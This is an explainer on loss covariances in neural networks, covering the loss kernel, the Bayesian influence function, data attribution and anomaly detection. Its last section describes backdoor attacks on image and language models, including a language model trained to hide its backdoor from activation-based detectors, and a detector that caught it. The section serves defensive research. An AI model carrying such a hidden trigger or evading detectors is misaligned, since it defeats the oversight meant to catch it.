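If the structure comes from learning, it should be absent before training and appear gradually. Adam and colleagues computed maps at five checkpoints of an Inception-v1 model, with the same UMAP settings and with links between same-label images removed:

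| Training step | Structure on the map |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, apart from a few unexplained outliers |
| 710 | A rough split between animals and objects |
| 1,388 | The first clear clusters, including dogs |
| 3,290 | Many distinct subgroups |
| 5,298 | A stable map that resembles the WordNet hierarchy |

The untrained network's blank map is a useful control. The network received the same images, so neither similar pixels nor UMAP alone can have produced the later clusters.

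The order in which the groups appear is less certain, because the evidence is visual and the paper reports neither the lift for the checkpoints nor the sampling settings for these runs. Because the size of the weights changes during training, the same γ can be a large perturbation at one stage and a small one at another. Untrained weights are not in a low-loss region, so the first kernel can't describe one. Reporting the lift at each checkpoint for several values of γ would show whether broad categories emerge before narrow ones.

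### Missing comparisons

Adam and colleagues did not compute an activation-based or gradient-based kernel on the same images, so their results do not show that the loss kernel finds anything simpler methods miss. Activations alone can reveal the WordNet hierarchy. In *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) studied DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels. They used sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as a small number of active features. In a late layer, 90 features each responded to every ImageNet class in some broader category, such as whales, woodwind instruments or warships. They studied a different network, so their result can't settle which method works better.

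When the pull is strong, the loss kernel has a simple relationship to activation similarity. The formula for the last layer has a counterpart in every fully connected layer, which contributes the dot product of the two inputs' activations times the dot product of their error signals, the derivatives of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. Two inputs with similar activations can therefore have a covariance near zero, or a negative one, if reducing their losses would require unrelated or opposite changes to the network's outputs. Comparing the two measures on the same images would show how often this happens.

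Kreer and colleagues came closest to a gradient-based comparison. For several Inception-v1 images, they showed the training images with the most strongly correlated losses beside those chosen by EK-FAC, which approximates influence functions from gradients and curvature. The two methods often chose similar or identical images. This makes the correlated images less likely to be an artefact of SGLD, but it also suggests that EK-FAC can find many of them without sampling. In separate retraining tests on small images, loss covariances did better than plain gradient products, so sampling may add information beyond the gradients.

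The obvious baseline for finding the mislabelled images is the loss itself. Adam and colleagues do not report whether Inception-v1 learned the 1,000 wrong labels. If it did not, those images would have had high losses at w*, and sorting by loss would have found them with one forward pass per image. If it did, their losses would have been low and the variance would be more useful.

*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) compared other methods for detecting wrong labels and found that none was best everywhere. The most reliable one averages the network's probabilities for an image over all training epochs, then measures how far the given label's average falls below that of the most probable other label. This requires predictions saved during training, whereas the loss variance can be computed from the final weights and the training data.

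Self-influence, the estimated effect of a training example on its own loss, is more closely related to K(z, z). *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) recommends it over plain loss for finding wrong labels. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) evaluates it by AUC with 10% of the labels wrong. Running these detectors on the same 1,000 images would show whether the loss variance is worth the extra computation.

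Adam and colleagues caution that the kernel shows correlation, not causation, and recommend it for generating hypotheses. Each SGLD draw changes all the sampled weights at once, so a high covariance does not identify the weights responsible or prove that two inputs depend on one mechanism. Testing for a shared mechanism would require finding a candidate component, disabling it, and checking whether losses rise on both inputs but stay about the same on unrelated ones.

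## How to use loss covariances for data attribution and anomaly detection

We can use loss covariances to work out how the average loss on one input would change if another input counted for more in training. Data attribution, which means tracing a network's behaviour back to particular training examples, depends on causal questions like this one.

### Classical influence functions

The direct way to measure a training example's effect on a model is to delete the example, retrain and see what changes. Doing this for each of a million examples takes a million training runs. An influence function estimates the effect without retraining.

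Give each training example zᵢ a weight cᵢ, normally 1, so that L(w) = Σₖ cₖ ℓ(zₖ; w), and suppose that training reaches a minimum w*. The slope of L is zero there. If cᵢ changes slightly, the minimum must move so that the slope stays zero, which gives

∇ℓ(zᵢ; w*) + H ∂w*/∂cᵢ = 0.

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L, which describes how the training loss curves. Solving for ∂w*/∂cᵢ and multiplying by the slope of the loss on a query z gives the classical influence of zᵢ on z:

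IF(zᵢ, z) = -∇ℓ(z; w*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(zᵢ; w*).

Influence functions use the inverse of the Hessian H because giving a training example extra weight moves the minimum far in directions where the training loss is flat and only a little where it curves sharply. In a neural network the loss is exactly flat along some directions, so H has no inverse. H is also enormous, with four trillion entries for a network with two million parameters.

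The usual remedy for flat directions is damping, which replaces H with H + δI, adding δ to every curvature. To handle the size of H, EK-FAC treats each layer separately and approximates its curvature matrix using two much smaller ones. Kreer and colleagues point out that no amount of data removes the error from this assumed structure, and that EK-FAC covers only linear and convolutional layers.

### From an average to a covariance

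The Bayesian influence function (BIF) replaces the single point w* with an average over sampled weights. Put the example weights into the probe distribution:

p(w) = (1/Z) exp(-β Σₖ cₖ ℓ(zₖ; w) - (γ/2)‖w - w*‖²).

Now differentiate the average loss on z with respect to cᵢ. The exponential contributes a factor of -βℓ(zᵢ; w). The constant Z also depends on cᵢ, and contributes βE[ℓ(zᵢ; w)]. Therefore

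∂E[ℓ(z; w)]/∂cᵢ = -β E[ℓ(z; w) ℓ(zᵢ; w)] + β E[ℓ(z; w)] E[ℓ(zᵢ; w)] = -β K(z, zᵢ).

Kreer and colleagues define the BIF at β = 1, where it equals -K. This result is exact, needs no inverse, and holds even if w* is not a minimum. However, the derivative keeps the centre of the Gaussian fixed at the old w*, so it describes how the average shifts near the existing network, but a new training run may end up elsewhere.

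To compare the two kinds of influence, suppose that the sampled weights are roughly Gaussian around w*, with covariance matrix (βH + γI)⁻¹, and that each loss is roughly linear there. Then

-β K(z, zᵢ) ≈ -∇ℓ(z; w*)ᵀ (H + (γ/β)I)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(zᵢ; w*).

This is the classical influence function with damping γ/β. Kreer and colleagues derive the case β = 1, where the damping is γ. The BIF also includes higher-order terms, such as those from the curvature of the individual losses.

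A positive covariance corresponds to a negative influence, which means that giving the training example more weight lowers the average loss on the query. For example, suppose that a training photograph of a dog and a query photograph of a sparrow have a loss covariance of 0.2, with β = 1. The Bayesian influence function (BIF) is then -0.2, so raising the dog photograph's weight from 1 to 1.1 lowers the average loss on the sparrow photograph by about 0.02.

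Whether a training example counts as helpful can depend on the damping. For a photograph of a lemon, Kreer and colleagues found that training images of oranges were helpful according to the BIF but harmful according to EK-FAC. They suggest that both are right at different resolutions, because oranges help a network recognise fruit but make it harder to tell lemons from oranges.

The formula above shows how this could happen. Suppose the lemon's loss has slopes of 3 and 1 along two directions, the orange's has slopes of 3 and -1, and the mean training loss has curvatures of 10 and 0.1. Without damping, multiplying the two slopes in each direction, dividing by the curvature and adding the results gives 9/10 - 1/0.1 = -9.1, so the orange is harmful. With damping of 100 (the ratio of γ to nβ in the paper's ImageNet run) added to each curvature, the result is 9/110 - 1/100.1 ≈ 0.07, so the orange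 is helpful. Since the sign can depend on γ, it is worth checking at other values of γ before drawing conclusions from it.

### All pairs instead of a ranking of causes

The BIF and the loss kernel use the same covariances for different purposes. Attribution with the BIF pairs each training example with one query and ranks the examples as possible causes of the model's behavior on that query. For the loss kernel, Adam and colleagues use the covariances between all pairs of inputs, whether or not the model was trained on them, to map the data.

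An input outside the training set has weight 0, and the derivative -βK predicts the effect of starting to include it. The loss correlation R can't be interpreted this way, because the rescaling removes the size of the effect.

Adam and colleagues acknowledge that one could also build a symmetric kernel from classical influence functions and map it the same way, but they argue that such a kernel would lack the justification that singular learning theory gives theirs.

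### Tests against retraining

The linear datamodelling score (LDS) measures how well attribution scores predict the results of retraining. Computing it requires training many models on random subsets of the data and recording their losses on a set of queries. For each subset, adding up the influence scores of the examples in it gives a predicted loss for each query. The LDS is the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

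Kreer and colleagues, who published the BIF at ICLR 2026, tested it on ResNet-9, an image classifier with about two million weights, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They retrained the network 100 times and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. The BIF roughly matched EK-FAC. It was slightly better when they scored a small part of the training set and slightly worse, within the margin of error, when they scored more of it. Both beat gradient similarity, the dot product of two loss gradients. EK-FAC was about five times faster than the BIF.

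The BIF and EK-FAC scores agreed within each seed but varied widely between seeds. Kreer and colleagues conclude that either the LDS is an unreliable measure or influence functions generally miss the true effect of individual examples. The training set-up may also have contributed, because they trained the scored network for eight epochs (passes through the data) but the retrained networks for only one.

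The paper's formula for the LDS ranks the queries within each retrained model, whereas the original LDS, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, ranks the retrained models for each query. If the code follows the printed formula, a method can score well by identifying photographs that are hard for every model, without predicting the effect of changing the training data.

The BIF did worse on a language model. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M, which has 14 million weights, on Wikipedia text, and retrained it on 100 random halves of the data. The LDS was 0.221 for EK-FAC, 0.198 for gradient similarity and 0.110 for the BIF. The BIF's score was the best from a wide search over settings. They attribute the gap to SGLD sampling still being immature, and expect better samplers and settings to close it.

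That explanation is plausible up to a point. When γ is large, exact covariances are proportional to gradient similarity, so a perfect sampler should score about 0.198. (Kreer and colleagues perturbed only the attention weights in their language models, which may explain some of the shortfall.) But the BIF would then only match gradient similarity, which takes much less compute. The experiment gives no reason to expect that better sampling would make the BIF match EK-FAC.

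### Larger models and single tokens

The BIF's speed advantage appears in larger networks. Kreer and colleagues scored 400 training sequences against 18 queries on Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights. On the largest, the BIF was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC and used the same amount of GPU memory. Much of the difference comes from fitting EK-FAC's curvature matrices, which can be saved and reused, so the advantage shrinks as the number of queries grows. The BIF also has to run every candidate training sequence through the network at every draw, which makes it unsuitable for searching an entire pretraining corpus.

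Checking the scores' accuracy by retraining models of this size would have taken too much compute, so the comparison shows only that the BIF is faster. In one example, the query was a passage in which an assistant describes its objective function. The three most influential sequences under each method had no obvious connection to it, and much of the BIF's influence came from words and punctuation that the texts shared.

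The results for single tokens (words or pieces of words) are easier to interpret. A language model's loss on a text is the sum of its losses on the tokens, so the covariance between two texts is the sum of the covariances between their tokens. If the loss on each token is stored, all the token covariances can be computed from the same draws. In Pythia-2.8B, losses were strongly correlated for "She" and the French "elle", "3" and "three", and "objectives" and "goals".

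The output layer stayed fixed in these runs, so noise in its weights can't have produced the matches. But words with similar meanings may have similar output weights, in which case a change elsewhere in the network would affect their losses in similar ways. The examples were also selected, so a count of how often the strongest correlations link related words, compared with chance, would be better evidence.

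### Influence during training

An example that helps early in training can do harm later. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, give a theoretical reason to expect this. Suppose the sampled weights fall into an old solution U with probability π and a new solution V with probability 1 - π. Then

K(z, z′) = π K_U(z, z′) + (1 - π) K_V(z, z′) + π(1 - π) Δ(z) Δ(z′),

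where Δ(z) is the difference between the average losses on z in the two solutions. The last term is largest when π = ½, halfway through the transition. It is positive if the new solution is better on both inputs and negative if it is better on one and worse on the other. So influence can peak during a transition, and it can change sign.

One test of this used a small linear network that learns the properties of animals and plants. The network learned to tell animals from plants first, and mammals from birds later. Giving the dog more weight in training improved predictions for the sparrow during the first stage but worsened them during the second. Retraining without the dog gave a similar pattern over time. Leaving an example out for only a short period had the greatest effect when that period coincided with the peak in the Bayesian influence function (BIF).

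These experiments are good evidence that influence changes, but weaker evidence for the two-solution explanation. Lee and colleagues also derived a classical influence function for this network, and it showed the same pattern even though it describes only one solution at a time. The peaks may occur simply because gradients are large while the network is learning fastest.

Lee and colleagues studied induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text, in Pythia models. The influence between tokens in such patterns began to grow at about training step 128 and peaked at around step 30,000, which is consistent with earlier findings about when the induction circuit develops. Opening and closing delimiters, such as brackets, had a helpful influence on each other very early in training and a harmful one later. In a smaller model, giving induction patterns extra weight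 as the circuit began to form sped up its development more than doing so earlier. Finding out how an example contributed to learning therefore requires scores from several checkpoints.

A susceptibility uses the same kind of covariance to connect an input to a component of the network, such as an attention head. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet replace one of the two losses with the model's overall loss when only that component's weights vary and all others keep their trained values. The negative covariance between this loss and a token's loss relative to the average loss predicts how extra training on the token would affect the component. By reweighting tokens according to their susceptibilities, Wang and Murfet sped up or delayed the formation of the induction circuit in a language model with three million weights.

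### What influence scores predict

Two studies from late 2026 tested classical influence scores in language models. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used EK-FAC to find fine-tuning examples that affect abstention, where a model declines to answer a question with no reliable answer. In four models with one to seven billion parameters, they took 2.5% of the data from each end of the influence ranking and either doubled its weight or deleted it. The effects were weak and inconsistent, and sometimes the opposite of what the scores predicted.

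They then kept the questions in the same examples but rewrote the responses to teach the model either to abstain or to answer. This strongly changed the model's behaviour in the intended direction, and did so more than rewriting randomly chosen examples. So the scores identified examples relevant to abstention but failed to predict the effect of reweighting them, which is what an influence score is defined to predict. Luo and colleagues also computed BIF scores, which rose when the responses were rewritten as abstentions, but they did not use the BIF to choose examples for reweighting.

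Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked what the top-ranked examples contain. They trained one model on a full corpus and a second on the same corpus after removing all the sentences they could find with a given grammatical construction or fact. For each test sentence that only the first model got right, they counted how many of the ten most influential training sentences were among those removed.

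The best method reached 86% for constructions such as "there are few cars", but only 30% for reflexives such as "himself". Plain keyword search found relevant sentences for reflexives every time. For facts, the best result was 35% on one corpus and 26% on Wikipedia. With K-FAC, a simpler relative of EK-FAC, 66% of the top sentences for Wikipedia facts mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris but not France. Sindlinger and colleagues regard many of these sentences as indirectly relevant, but someone looking for the source of a fact would often not find it in them.

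Neither study tests how well the BIF ranks examples, but its leading term is a damped classical influence, so it may have these problems too.

### Detecting anomalous inputs

Adam and colleagues suggested using the loss kernel to detect anomalies. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) developed a detector based on the same correlations and tested it mainly on backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker has trained into a network so that a certain trigger in the input produces an output the attacker chose.

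The detector flags a new input if its loss correlates only weakly with the losses of a small set of trusted examples. The input's correct label is unknown, so the detector computes the loss using the network's prediction as the label. Keenan and colleagues prefer correlations to covariances because anomalous inputs tend to have unusually large loss variance, as the mislabelled ImageNet photographs did.

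They argue that this works because a backdoor has to leave normal performance intact, so it must rely mostly on directions in which the loss on trusted examples is flat. Normal inputs depend more on the steep directions. If the two sets of directions were completely separate, the leading term of the covariance between a triggered input and a trusted one would be zero. In real networks they overlap, so the correlation is lower than for normal inputs, but not zero.

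Keenan and colleagues measured success by a defence rating. A rating of 1 means that the defence stops a fully effective attack without reducing normal accuracy, and 0.5 means no net benefit. Across seven attacks and four image datasets, the detector's best version averaged 0.93, against 0.83 for the next best method. Both ratings are likely to be lower in practice, because Keenan and colleagues chose the detection thresholds that gave the highest ratings on the test data. They did this for both methods, which makes the comparison fairer. The detector's advantage was smaller when the attacker had altered less of the training data. With 0.1% altered instead of 5%, it was rated 0.63, against 0.59 for the runner-up.

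In language models with two and eight billion weights, the detector separated triggered from normal inputs with an AUC of at least 0.98. One of these models had been trained to hide its backdoor from detectors that examine activations. On that model, the new detector had an AUC of 1.00, compared with 0.91 for the best activation-based detector.

The last-layer noise that correlates the losses of same-label inputs is unlikely to explain the results on images. A triggered image has the label the attacker chose, so this noise should raise its correlation with trusted images of that class and make it harder to detect.

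Keenan and colleagues read too much into the arithmetic experiment. They say it demonstrates that the covariances capture reliance on distinct circuits, which is more than Adam and colleagues claim. The detector's benchmark results do not depend on this interpretation.

A weak correlation shows only that the network handles an input differently from the trusted examples. The input may be legitimate but of a kind the trusted set lacks. In one of the image models, photographs from an unfamiliar dataset formed groups separate from both normal and triggered images. Anyone using the detector therefore needs a trusted set that covers the normal range of inputs and some way to investigate what it flags. Because the sampling requires a lot of computation, Keenan and colleagues suggest screening inputs with an activation-based detector, which requires less, and using theirs to check the suspicious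 ones.
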